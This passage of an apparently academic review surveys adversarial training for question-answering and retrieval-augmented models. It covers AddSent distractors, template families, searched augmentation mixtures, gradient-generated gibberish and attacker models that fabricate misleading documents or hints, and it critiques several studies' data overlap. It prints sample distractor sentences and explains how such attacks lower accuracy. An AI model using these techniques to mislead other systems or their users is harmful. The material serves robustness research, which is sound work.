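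They concluded that the model had overfitted to AddSent's patterns, and they expected more varied distractors to prevent this. But ELECTRA-small got worse on AddSent as the share of AddSent data in its training set rose above 20%, whereas a model that had overfitted to AddSent should have improved on it. BiDAF did improve in the inoculation experiments, where Liu and colleagues gave an already trained model a little AddSent data. After 400 examples, it had recovered more than 60% of the performance it had lost to the distractors, while its score on the original questions fell by 7%. ELECTRA-small's scores on the two tests fell together, which suggests that it was failing to learn question answering in general.

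### The 715 added examples

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added 715 examples to the 1,779 AddSent examples in the adversarial training set, an increase of 40%. They illustrate the four families with a passage that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and already contains a distractor giving 1887.

| Family | Sentence added to the Eiffel Tower passage | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged paraphrase | "Some might argue it was 1887, though this is debated." | 217 |
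| Entity swap | "However, some records indicate Gustave Eiffel instead." | 211 |
| Negation | "Contrary to popular belief, 1887 is not the correct answer." | 221 |
| Misleading number | "Some sources cite 1887 as an alternative figure." | 66 |

A model may need very few examples to learn stock phrases like these. Liu and colleagues also tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One test set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair, which led the models to predict contradictions that weren't there. For one model, 100 training examples closed over 90% of the gap. Three of the four families here have more than 200 examples each. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh show one wording per family and don't report how many others they used, so the families may have been much more varied than the wordings shown.

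The entity swap has a more basic fault, because the question asks when the tower was built and the distractor names a person. A model can reject "Gustave Eiffel" because it isn't a date, without considering what the sentence claims. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh define this family as wrong entities of the same type, so the example may be unrepresentative. But if many of the 211 were like it, the model got little practice choosing between two plausible answers.

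The hedged paraphrase and the misleading number both present 1887 as a doubtful alternative to 1889 and differ only in wording. A test on one after training on the other would therefore be easy to pass.

Unlike AddSent's distractors, the four sentences don't look much like the question. They mention neither the tower nor its construction and only make sense as comments on what came before. Three of them comment on 1887, the fake answer already in the passage, and the negation states outright that it is wrong. That sentence would make the passage easier for a model undecided between 1887 and 1889. The model could learn to reject any answer that another sentence casts doubt on, but this would not help on the AddSent test, which adds a single statement and no commentary.

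### Results on AddSent and on the original questions

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh repeated all five mixtures with the enlarged adversarial set. The table gives ELECTRA-small's EM scores with AddSent alone and with the four families added.

| Clean to adversarial data | AddSent test, AddSent alone | AddSent test, families added | Change | Original questions, AddSent alone | Original questions, families added | Change |
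|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 64.78 | 63.43 | −1.35 | 63.54 | 64.93 | +1.39 |
| 80 to 20 | 66.57 | 63.48 | −3.09 | 62.85 | 66.60 | +3.75 |
| 70 to 30 | 50.90 | 51.97 | +1.07 | 50.19 | 53.94 | +3.75 |
| 60 to 40 | 47.02 | 49.49 | +2.47 | 46.75 | 51.71 | +4.96 |
| 50 to 50 | 45.62 | 52.13 | +6.51 | 44.87 | 52.20 | +7.33 |

Another table in the study lists a clean EM of 48.82 for the 60-to-40 mixture with AddSent alone, which would reduce the gain in that row from 4.96 to 2.89.

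The added families raised clean EM at every ratio, and scores on both tests rose most where the original training had done worst. The improved 50-to-50 model still scored 52.13 on AddSent, below the 53.99 of the model trained without distractors. No mixture brought clean EM within 11 points of the baseline. At the 80-to-20 ratio, which had originally given the best AddSent score, the added families lowered that score by three points.

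Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then trained ELECTRA-base at this ratio. The last two rows below are from two further experiments in which they changed the training objective.

| ELECTRA-base, training | EM on AddSent | EM on original questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| 80% SQuAD, 20% AddSent | 88.43 | 89.97 |
| The same ratio, four families added | 86.12 | 87.92 |
| 80-to-20 mix, extra weight on negation | 88.93 | 90.07 |
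| 80-to-20 mix, contrastive loss on entities | 89.89 | 90.73 |

The larger model did far better than the small one after adversarial training, but the four families again lowered its AddSent score, by 2.31 points. They also lowered clean EM, which they had raised in the small model, by 2.05 points.

These losses are weak evidence against variety, because AddSent was the only adversarial test. Wang and Bansal's model had also scored slightly lower on that test when trained on AddSentDiverse than when trained on AddSent. Training on AddSentDiverse did better only when they changed the distractor's position or fake answers.

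Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test on a held-out family either, so their experiment shows how the additions affected resistance to AddSent, but not whether the additions produced any resistance to new kinds of distractor. They acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other attacks, and they list other adversarial datasets as future work.

### The capacity explanation

According to Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, ELECTRA-small has too few parameters to learn AddSent's patterns and those of four new families at the same time. If so, ELECTRA-base, which has eight times as many parameters, should benefit from the new families, or at least not get worse. But it lost almost as much on AddSent as the small model did, and it lost clean accuracy too. They argue that the larger model had enough capacity for both kinds of pattern, but they also suggest that the new examples diluted the AddSent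 data. Dilution doesn't depend on limited capacity, so it could equally explain the small model's results.

Size clearly made some difference. ELECTRA-base led ELECTRA-small by 14.91 points on AddSent before any adversarial training, and by 21.86 after training on the original 80-to-20 mix. The increase of about seven points might reflect a greater ability to learn from distractors, but it can't be attributed to parameter count alone because the larger model also had more pretraining. In the original *ELECTRA* experiments, the base version used about 46 times as much computation as the small one.

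Another experiment with ELECTRA-small is harder to reconcile with a capacity limit. *Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write five AddSent-style distractors for each SQuAD question and trained the model on 64,280 examples, each with at least one distractor. When trained with one distractor per passage, the model scored 84.2 F1 on test passages of the same kind, compared with 29.3 for a model trained without distractors. Training on distractors lowered the score on the original questions, but the models trained with four or five per passage still scored above 75 F1. If a 14-million-parameter model could not cope with 30% adversarial data, it should have failed badly when all of its training data was adversarial.

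Marcus's experiment also produced some transfer without any new distractor families. The model trained on one distractor had learned a narrow shortcut, and scored only 34.4 F1 when two distractors came at the end and 24.1 when one came at the beginning. The models trained on four or five distractors scored above 70 on most test sets with distractors at the beginning, a position they had never seen in training. The exception, which Marcus could not explain, was a single distractor at the beginning, where they scored below 40. These models may have learned to discount both sentences at the end of the passage and sentences that come in groups with nearly the same form. A single distractor at the beginning would match neither cue.

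### Shortage of data

A third study of ELECTRA-small suggests why Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's versions did so badly on the original questions. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) trained the model on all of SQuAD, then for one more epoch on up to 700 AddOneSent examples. With 700 randomly chosen examples, EM on AddOneSent rose from 63.63 to 74.60, while clean EM fell only from 78.54 to 76.39. In the 2026 study, by contrast, a model with nearly the same starting score lost about 15 points of clean EM.

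Part of Chen and Tanrikulu's improvement came from the distractor's position. When they shuffled the sentences in the test passages, the same training raised EM by 5.4 points instead of 11. Selecting the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most from epoch to epoch increased the gain on shuffled passages to 6.6 points. Their result shows that the small model could become more resistant to this attack without losing its ability to answer ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that the model had learned a general rule.

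The most likely difference is where training started. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say they started with a pretrained ELECTRA-base that had not yet been trained in question answering. If they did the same with the small model, it had to learn the whole task from the mixture. The enlarged 80-to-20 mixture contained 10,570 clean examples, about an eighth of SQuAD's training set.

The paper doesn't give the number of clean examples for the other ratios. If each mixture used all of the roughly 1,780 AddSent examples, an 80-to-20 mixture would contain about 7,100 clean examples and a 50-to-50 mixture only about 1,780. Raising the adversarial share from 20% to 50% would then cut the clean data by three-quarters, which could explain why both scores fell together.

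This account also explains why the four families seemed to improve the failed mixtures. A 50-to-50 mixture with 2,495 adversarial examples also has 2,495 clean ones, so the additions would have increased the clean data by 40% too. Extra data help most when there is little to begin with, and the gains in clean EM did grow as the clean share shrank, from 1.39 points at 90-to-10 to 7.33 at 50-to-50. The improvement can't be credited to variety because the four families weren't compared with an equal number of extra AddSent or ordinary SQuAD examples.

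Larger models also need fewer examples, so a small model that lacks data could appear to lack capacity. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) compares twenty question-answering models after training on different amounts of SQuAD. With the full training set, BERT-large scored 2.7 EM points higher than BERT-base. Its lead was 5.1 points with 10,000 examples and 17.3 with 1,000. ELECTRA-base could likewise have handled the small mixtures because it needed fewer examples, even if it could not store more patterns.

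### Dilution of the AddSent signal

Adding the four families reduced AddSent's share of the 80-to-20 training data from 20% to about 14%. Under the dilution explanation, the model learned less about AddSent because AddSent made up less of its training data.

The mixing experiment gives a rough estimate of the dilution effect. Without the new families, ELECTRA-small scored 64.78 on AddSent when the share was 10% and 66.57 when it was 20%, so a share of 14% should give about 65.4. With the families added, the model scored 63.48. On this estimate, dilution explains roughly one of the three points it lost. The rest might come from harmful examples or from chance, since each result rests on a single reported score. Dilution also doesn't explain why ELECTRA-base got worse on the original questions. Distractors that make the label invalid could explain it, but the additions made up only 5.5% of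 the training data, so a few hundred examples would need to have had a large effect.

Mixing families can strengthen the defence against each one. *destroR* (2025) tests Bangla-language models against five attacks that reword a text while keeping its meaning. Models trained on all the attack families together resisted every attack better than models trained on any single family. A paraphrasing attack succeeded 14.1% of the time after combined training and 16.4% after training on paraphrases alone. The strongest attack succeeded 51.7% of the time after combined training and 56.2% after single-family training. Training on one attack also gave some protection against the others, which suggests that the attacks share features.

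The Eiffel Tower templates have less in common with AddSent. A model resists AddSent by checking whether a sentence that repeats the question's wording answers the question. It can reject the four templates by their phrasing or, in the entity example, by the type of answer. Training on one kind may therefore help little against the other. The comparison with *destroR* is limited because the combined training may have included more adversarial examples in total, and the researchers had not yet finished testing the undefended models.

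### Training aimed at particular errors

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh had more success with two methods that each targeted one kind of error. They chose the targets by classifying the mistakes that ELECTRA-small made on AddSent before adversarial training. By their count, 40.4% of the errors involved negation and 29.9% involved substituting one entity for another, and some errors involved both.

The first method gives more weight to examples that contain a negation. If ℓ_start and ℓ_end are the usual losses for predicting where the answer begins and ends, the training loss over N examples is

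L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (ℓ_start,ᵢ + ℓ_end,ᵢ),

where wᵢ is 3 for an example with a negation and 1 for any other. They also generated two kinds of new example. In one, a negated sentence joins the passage and the answer stays the same. In the other, a negation goes into the sentence that held the answer, and the correct response becomes "no answer".

A model that never answers from a negated sentence would get both kinds of new example right, because the negated sentence is a distractor in the first kind and no longer supplies an answer in the second. Only the ordinary training examples with negations, about 800 by the study's count, could discourage this shortcut. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test the model on questions whose correct answer is in a negated sentence, so they would not have noticed if it had learned the shortcut.

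This method raised EM on AddSent by only 0.50 points over the 80-to-20 mix. The 2026 study suggests that the gain was small because ordinary adversarial training had already dealt with most negations. Another possible explanation is that many of the errors attributed to negation had other causes. The study found negations in 7.6% of its training examples but counted 845 negation errors in a set of 3,560 AddSent items, or 23.7% of the set, so the two figures must rest on different definitions. Jia and Liang's hand count of AddSent's changes had no category for negation.

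Some of the other error tables are also inconsistent. One implies that the small model answered 41.3% of the AddSent items correctly and another implies 53.7%, while the model's reported score is 53.99. The study's conclusion mentions 200 classified failures, but the tables cover 2,089. The tables are therefore a weak basis for deciding which family most needs attention.

The second method teaches the model to rank the right entity above others of the same type. A program finds the names, dates and places in each passage. If the answer is a date, up to five other dates from the passage become rivals. The model gives each candidate a score S, the sum of its scores for the candidate's first and last words. The contrastive loss is then

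L_contrastive = −log [ exp(S_correct) / (exp(S_correct) + Σᵢ exp(S_rival,ᵢ)) ].

For the lighthouse passage with the Marlow distractor, the correct answer is 1874 and the wrong answers are 1911 and 1869, which comes from the distractor. Suppose the model scores 1874 at 5, 1911 at 3 and 1869 at 5. The loss is 0.76, and it falls to 0.17 if training lowers the score of 1869 to 2. At the start, training pushes 1869 down about seven times as hard as 1911 because its score is higher.

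The ordinary loss already penalises every wrong position in the passage, so the new term mainly concentrates the penalty on plausible mistakes. The total loss is

L_total = (1 − α) L_QA + α L_contrastive,

where L_QA is the ordinary loss and α is 0.5, giving the two parts equal weight.

This method is a promising alternative to templates. It takes rival entities from the passage itself as well as from distractors, so the rivals share no wording or position. In the training data, 57% of the examples had suitable entities, with an average of 2.3 rivals each. The method can't help when the answer isn't an entity. It also treats every other entity of the right type as wrong, which would be a mistake if the passage gave the same date in two forms.

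The entity method raised AddSent EM by 1.46 points and clean EM by 0.76. The reported percentages fit a test set of 1,780 items, so the AddSent gain is 26 more correct answers, compared with nine for the negation method. A gain of nine could easily be chance, since if the two models had disagreed on 99 items, the split would have been 54 to 45. The gain of 26 is more convincing, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh acknowledge that limited computing power restricted the number of training runs for each setting.

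It is also unclear which change produced the gain. Besides the contrastive loss, they added entity-substitution examples equal to 20% of the data and gave entity-rich examples 2.5 times the usual weight. They also used a higher learning rate than the one they report for training ELECTRA-base with the four families. Some of the gain may have come from better answer boundaries. In their error analysis, 30.6% of mistakes were partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", which EM counts as wrong. A simple program that extended answers to the full name raised the baseline models' EM by 2.30 points, a larger gain than either new loss gave the 80-to-20 model. Since the contrastive loss trains the model on complete entities, it could have had a similar effect. F1 would help separate better boundaries from better resistance to distractors, but the study reports only EM.

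### Possible overlap between training and test questions

A more serious doubt is that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh may have used SQuAD's development set, the part set aside for testing, for both training and testing. They report training ELECTRA-base on 10,570 clean examples and measuring clean EM on the development set. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) lists exactly 10,570 questions in that set and 87,599 in the training set. The overlap is inferred from the matching numbers, since Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't state which part of SQuAD their clean examples came from. In another passage they also give 10,570 as the size of the whole 80-to-20 mixture, so the figure itself may be unreliable.

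ELECTRA-base's scores strengthen the suspicion. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, the same model reached 78.31 EM after training on 10,000 SQuAD examples and 85.88 after training on the full training set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report 89.97 after training on about 10,000 clean questions and a batch of distractors. Even the largest model in *ELECTRA*, with 335 million parameters, scored only 89.7. A base model seems unlikely to beat that with so little training data unless there was some overlap.

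The small model's results fit this explanation less well, because a model trained on its test questions should have scored higher than 62.85 on them. Three epochs may have been too few for a model of that size to memorise the answers, or the small model's runs may have used different data.

AddSent creates a second possible overlap between training and test data, even if the clean examples came from the training set. Jia and Liang built it from 1,000 development questions, many with several alternative distractors. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's error analysis covers 3,560 AddSent items, but nearly all their AddSent scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, half of the total. They used 1,779 training examples, so they appear to have divided the items evenly between training and testing.

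They don't describe how they split the data. If they divided the items at random, many questions would be in both halves, with the same answer and a different distractor. There are about 3.6 items per question. For a question with four items, the chance that the training half contains at least one of the other three items for a given test item is about seven in eight. Dividing the data by question would have avoided this overlap.

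Some of the items may not contain a distractor. Chen and Tanrikulu found no distractor in 1,059 of the 1,787 items in the AddOneSent file, which suggests that the file includes the 1,000 original questions alongside the altered ones. If the AddSent file has the same structure, more than a quarter of its items are ordinary SQuAD questions. The 2026 scores would then not be comparable with Jia and Liang's, which count only the worst result for each question.

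ELECTRA-small's scores are consistent with an overlap through AddSent. After training on the original 80-to-20 mix, it scored 3.7 points higher on AddSent than on the clean questions. Adding a distractor shouldn't make a question easier, so the model may have recognised questions from the training half. The AddSent questions may also be easier than the average SQuAD question.

This second overlap can't explain all of ELECTRA-base's improvement on the original questions. AddSent draws on 1,000 of the 10,570 development questions, or 9.5%, and the model initially got 14.5% of the development set wrong. If those 1,000 questions were of average difficulty and training corrected every error among them, clean EM would rise by about 1.4 points, compared with the reported rise of 4.5 points.

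Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh emphasise that their best model did almost equally well with and without distractors, closing 94.9% of the original gap. Memorised answers would produce the same result, because a model that has memorised the answer to a question doesn't have to choose between the passage and the distractor. The overlap would affect both the runs with the four families and those without, so it doesn't by itself explain why adding them lowered the scores. But a difference of two points between two such models could come from how well each had memorised the questions, in which case it would be weak evidence of any difference in their resistance to distractors.

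## Six kinds of alteration, mixed equally or by search

Unlike Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's study, a 2020 experiment tested varied training on more than one kind of alteration. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal altered questions and passages in six ways, trained a model on all six, and scored it on individual alterations. They also scored a model trained only on AddSentDiverse and found that this training carried over almost completely to passages with two distractors, but hardly at all to reworded questions.

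### The six alterations

The examples below apply each alteration to the lighthouse passage. The question is still "In what year did builders finish the Harrow Lighthouse?", and the sentence that answers it is "Builders finished the tower in 1874."

| Alteration | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| AddSentDiverse | Add "Builders finished the Marlow Lighthouse in 1869" at a random point. | 1874 |
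| Several distractors | Add the Marlow sentence and, elsewhere, "Builders finished the Kestrel Lighthouse in 1902." | 1874 |
| Distractor containing the answer | Add "Builders finished the Marlow Lighthouse in 1874." | 1874, from the original sentence |
| Answer removed | Delete "Builders finished the tower in 1874" and add the Marlow sentence. | No answer |
| Paraphrased question | Ask "The year builders finished the Harrow Lighthouse was what?" | 1874 |
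| Paraphrased answer sentence | Change the sentence to "Constructors completed the tower in 1874." | 1874 |

The first four add distractors. The third is unusual because a model misled by it still returns the right string, so the scoring has to check which "1874" the model selected. The fourth also removes the answer, so the label changes and the model has to decline to answer. Maharana and Bansal could include it because they worked with SQuAD 2.0.

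The last two alterations reword text already in the passage, whereas the hedged paraphrases in the 2026 study were extra sentences offering a wrong answer. They also test the opposite skill, because a reworded answer sentence looks less like the question but still answers it. These are mild versions of the counterexamples that Jha and colleagues thought a model would need before it adopted a better rule than matching words. Programs can produce them by rearranging a question's syntax or swapping in synonyms, though this sometimes changes the meaning.

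### Equal mixing

Maharana and Bansal first chose each kind of alteration with equal probability and added the altered examples to the training data of RoBERTa-base, a Transformer with the same design as BERT but more pretraining. F1 rose from 45.31 to 79.44 with two distractors and from 43.67 to 60.91 on paraphrased questions, but fell from 81.17 to 78.83 on clean data.

After this training, the model scored about the same with two distractors as on the original questions. It still scored 18 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals, even though its training had included paraphrases. Some of the automatic paraphrases may have lost part of what the question asked, which training could not fix.

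The same fault could explain some of the lost clean accuracy, because a garbled question paired with its old answer teaches the model something false. Examples with the answer removed could also have lowered the score by making the model decline to answer too often. Neither explanation involves distractors that leave the answer in place, so the 2.34-point loss does not measure how much varied distractors reduce clean accuracy.

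### Transfer from AddSentDiverse alone

A model that trains on six alterations and does well on the same six may have learned a separate exception for each. Maharana and Bansal therefore trained RoBERTa-base with AddSentDiverse as the only alteration and tested it on four it had not seen.

| Unseen alteration | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training on AddSentDiverse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
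| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.52 | +31.21 |
| Paraphrased answer sentence | 71.97 | 77.28 | +5.31 |
| Paraphrased question | 43.67 | 45.23 | +1.56 |
| Answer removed | 77.75 | 70.91 | −6.84 |

On passages with two distractors, AddSentDiverse alone produced 91% of the gain from equal mixing. But the two-distractor test is barely a new family. Both sentences come from the program that made the training distractors, and any cue that identifies one also identifies the other. The result does rule out a shortcut that depends on the passage having exactly one odd sentence. Marcus's ELECTRA-small seems to have learned a similarly narrow shortcut from single distractors. AddSentDiverse's random placement and the larger model probably explain part of the difference.

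On paraphrased questions, AddSentDiverse gave only 9% of the gain that equal mixing did. Learning to reject a sentence that matches the question too well does little to help a model recognise a reworded question.

The gain on paraphrased answer sentences is harder to explain. Rewording the answer sentence had lowered the ordinary model's score by about nine points, and training on AddSentDiverse recovered more than half of that loss without including a single paraphrase. The distractors may have made word matching less reliable, so that the model depended on it less and was less affected by a few synonyms. If so, the training taught the model slightly more than Jha and colleagues would have predicted. By the same reasoning, though, the score on paraphrased questions should also have risen, and it barely did. This may be because the paraphrased questions were changed more, since new syntax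 can rearrange a whole sentence while synonyms leave most of it intact.

The drop when the answer is missing is the most useful of the four results, because the test passages contain the same kind of distractor that the model trained on. A distractor normally leaves the right answer in place, so training on distractors rewards a model for skipping the distractor and continuing to look. When the answer is gone, the model probably still rejects the distractor but then picks some other span. Tran and Kretchmar's models had the opposite fault and declined to answer too readily. Changing how often declining is correct in the training data can push a model from one fault towards the other without making it any better at judging whether a passage contains an answer.

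In this experiment, transfer varied with the task the model had to perform. It was strong when the model still had to reject lookalike sentences and find the answer elsewhere, weak when it had to recognise a reworded question, and negative when it should have given no answer. Classifying alterations by how a program makes them would miss this pattern. "Several distractors" and "answer removed" both add AddSentDiverse's sentences to the passage, but training on AddSentDiverse improved performance on the first and reduced it on the second.

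### Searching for the proportions

Equal mixing gives every alteration the same weight, whether it helps or not. Maharana and Bansal replaced it with a search for better proportions. Let p = (p₁, …, p₆) be the probabilities of applying the six alterations, and let θ(p) be the model that results from training on the original data plus the examples that p produces. The search looks for

p* = argmax F1_dev(θ(p)),

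where F1_dev is the score on a development set. Even if each probability can take only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, mixtures. Each one requires training and testing a model, so nobody can try them all. Ordinary gradient descent can't find p* either, because generating the examples and training the model stand between the probabilities and the score.

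Their first method, AutoAugment, adapts a technique from image classification and uses reinforcement learning:

1. A small neural network, the controller, proposes which alterations to apply and how often.
2. A program applies them to the training data.
3. A question-answering model trains on the result.
4. Its F1 on the development set becomes the controller's reward.
5. The controller makes choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats.

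The controller starts with no information about the mixtures, so it needs many trained models before its proposals improve. The second method, BayesAugment, makes better use of each trained model. It fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far, which gives every untried mixture a predicted F1, μ(p), and an uncertainty, σ(p). It then tries a mixture for which the two together are high. A common rule is to maximise μ(p) + κσ(p), where κ sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose κ is 1, one mixture has a predicted F1 of 40 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a predicted F1 of 39 with an uncertainty of 3. The search tries the second, because its total is 42 and the first's is 40.5. If the second mixture then scores only 37, the predictions for similar mixtures fall, and the search moves to different ones.

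The searched mixtures improved scores on the original dataset, on other English datasets, and on questions in German, Russian and Turkish. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with separately collected evidence documents, the model trained without alterations scored 36.01 F1 on the test set. Equal mixing raised this to 37.83 and BayesAugment to 40.99, so searching for the proportions added more (3.16 points) than using the alterations in equal amounts (1.82 points).

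However, the search for TriviaQA used development questions from TriviaQA, which gave BayesAugment information about the target dataset that equal mixing didn't have. This information was limited, because the search could use it only to set the proportions and the test questions were separate. Still, the result doesn't show that the method would find a good mixture for a dataset without labels. A team with labelled TriviaQA questions could also train on them directly, which would be the natural comparison.

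Another limit of the search matters more for distractors. It can only reweight alterations that someone has already written, and it gives more weight to those that raise the development score. If the development set contains no distractors of a certain family, the score doesn't measure protection against them, so the search may drop the training that provides it.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to the training data of large language models, where each trial takes far more compute. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) also uses Bayesian optimisation, but it chooses model size and training time along with the proportions, so that runs needing little compute can inform those needing more. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses scaling laws, formulas relating loss to the amount of data, to estimate a mixture's validation loss without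 retraining at every step.

### Changing the mixture during training

A searched mixture stays fixed during training, although the model's weaknesses change. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, instead chose the family of alteration based on the model's current errors. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched by a search system. Each question came in four versions. One had only a passage with the right answer. The other three added an off-topic passage, a related passage without the answer, or a passage in which a wrong entity replaced the answer.

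At each step, their method (RAAT) computes the loss on all four versions and trains on

L = L_max + 0.1 (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses. The first term concentrates on whichever version the model currently handles worst. The second keeps the model from becoming good at one version while neglecting another. A further term trains the model to classify which kind of passage it has received.

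With Llama 2 7B, RAAT averaged 86.35 F1 over the four versions, compared with 84.27 when every question appeared in all four versions with equal weight. Without the classification term it averaged 85.86, so most of the gain came from choosing what to train on. The clean score, with only the correct passage, also rose from 85.47 to 87.15. But Fang and colleagues tested on the same three families they trained on. Their classification term also rewards the model for telling the families apart, which a model with a separate shortcut for each family would do very well. *ARMOR* (2026) also adapts the training schedule to the model, but it chooses among three skills (recognizing what it already knows, checking retrieved passages and reasoning despite noise) according to how fast the model is improving at each.

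RAAT did less well when Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared it, in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, with a much simpler method that trains on a randomly chosen retrieved document. On Llama 3 8B, RAAT averaged 44.31 EM over four datasets, against 48.30 for random documents. The researchers conclude that elaborate robust training brings less benefit as models get stronger. RAAT does not illustrate this trend well, because it was already slightly behind random documents on the older Llama 2 (40.64 against 41.07). A better example is another method they tested, which penalises differences in performance between retrieval conditions. It beat random documents by 5.65 points on Llama 2 but lost to them by 1.44 on Llama 3.

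### Distractors from the model's own weaknesses

All these methods start from a list of alteration types. Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that no such list can be long enough, because the possible types of adversarial example are innumerable and a model trained on known types will remain vulnerable to new ones. They proposed generating misleading text from the current model's weaknesses, without specifying any type.

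Liu and colleagues insert ten empty slots between two sentences of a passage. Each slot holds a weighted average of word vectors, e′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ is the vector for word j and the weights in a slot add up to 1. The weights are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them, with the question-answering model fixed, to make the model place its answer inside the inserted text and assign less probability to the true answer. Another term in the objective pushes the text towards the wording of the question and the answer sentence, or away from it, so that the results don't all resemble the question. The method then keeps the word with the largest weight in each slot, adds the text to the passage with the original answer as the label, and retrains the model. It repeats this for up to five rounds, each time on a random 5% of the training data.

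The gibberish "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality" misled ERNIE 2.0 into answering "lighter quality" to a question about combustion and phlogiston theory. Gibberish has the advantage that it can't correctly answer the question, so the label stays valid.

The table gives the change in F1 after this training, compared with the same model trained on SQuAD alone.

| Model | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns | Original questions |
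|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | +1.2 | +12.1 | +3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| BERT-base | +7.3 | +35.7 | +17.9 | +2.5 | +7.0 | −0.5 |
| BERT-large | +2.9 | +27.9 | +12.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | +6.0 | +23.8 | +10.9 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last three adversarial sets, which look least like AddSent. Their method gained an average of 4.7 points on these sets, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse, and they take this as evidence of more general robustness. But about four-fifths of the 4.7-point gain comes from AddAnyExtend, which consists of meaningless strings. On the two sets with recognisable sentences, AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, their method gained about 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.3 for AddSentDiverse.

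Across the five sets, the gains are largest where the test text is gibberish and small where it is grammatical. Although nobody has to name a family of distractors, the method's design still limits training to one. Every text is ten words long, sits between two sentences, and draws on a vocabulary of at most 200 words, mostly related to the question and passage. The objection that there are too many families to list therefore applies to this method too, since it trains the model only against weaknesses that this search can find.

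Variety within the generated texts helped. Removing the term that controls resemblance to the question and answer sentence lowered BERT-base's average over the five sets from 73.0 to 69.7. Adding AddSentDiverse raised the average to 79.1, higher than either method alone, and the other three models also did best with both. The combination seems to help because AddSentDiverse's hand-written template supplies fluent sentences that the search can't find, and the search supplies strings that nobody would think to write.

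Other gradient-based methods, which make small changes to the word vectors of existing text instead of inserting new words, show the same weakness against AddSent. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that this improved performance on ordinary questions but did not defend against distractors designed with human knowledge. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that RoBERTa-base gained about 5 F1 on AddSent, and about one more with a refined version of the method, whereas AddSentDiverse gave BERT-base a gain of about 30.

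### Attackers that write fluent text

Language models can now write the misleading text, so it no longer has to be gibberish. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacker model to fabricate documents and a second model to answer questions despite them. The attacker earned more reward the further its document lowered the probability of the correct answer, and the two models took turns training. After two rounds, the answering model's exact-match score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, had risen from 46.26 to 54.21 when five of the ten documents it received were fabricated.

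A model other than the attacker wrote the fabricated test documents, which makes this a harder test than repeating the training attack. When Llama 3 70B wrote them, EM still rose from 41.36 to 46.34 after three rounds. On PopQA, a dataset absent from training, EM rose from 34.09 to 42.06 after one round, then fell to 37.62 and recovered to 40.15, so more rounds did not reliably help. Without shuffling the documents during training, F1 on Natural Questions was 2.2 points lower after the first round, which suggests that models could still use position as a cue seven years after AddSent.

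Fluent attackers make it harder to keep labels valid. An attacker can easily make the right answer seem unlikely by stating a wrong one as fact, which makes the passages contradict each other. The answering model might then choose between them by recognising the style of machine-written text. Testing it on another language model's fabrications wouldn't expose this shortcut if that model and the attacker write in a similar style.

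Mathematics avoids the problem, because a misleading hint can't change the answer to a question. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one model both writes such hints and solves problems despite them. The reward for a hint h on a question q is p(q) − p(q, h), the fall in the model's success rate when it sees the hint. A hint that lowers success from 90% to 40% earns 0.5, while no hint can earn more than 0.1 on a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time. The largest rewards therefore come from problems that the model usually solves without a hint but often fails with one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupts a model's partly written solutions. The model almost never recovered at first, so it had too few successes to learn from until training also included its own repairs.

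Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points on seven mathematics benchmarks at three model sizes. Using controlled comparisons, they attribute the gains to an attacker that keeps changing and rule out extra computation or a fixed set of hints as the cause. These findings support Liu and colleagues' central idea better than the 2020 results did. The hints also worked on models that had no part in the training. Hints written by the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by four to five points.

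## Four attacks mixed, and a test that reverses the cue

A model that has learned to reject sentences resembling the question will do well on any test in which all such sentences are false. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2021) tests for this shortcut with passages in which the question-like sentence is true. Training a model on four kinds of attack at once raised its accuracy on all four, but it scored below chance when the added sentence was true.

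### Exam questions with four options

The researchers built their benchmark, AdvRACE, by altering questions from the RACE dataset. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected RACE's 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18, and set aside 4,934 for testing. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing scores about 25%.

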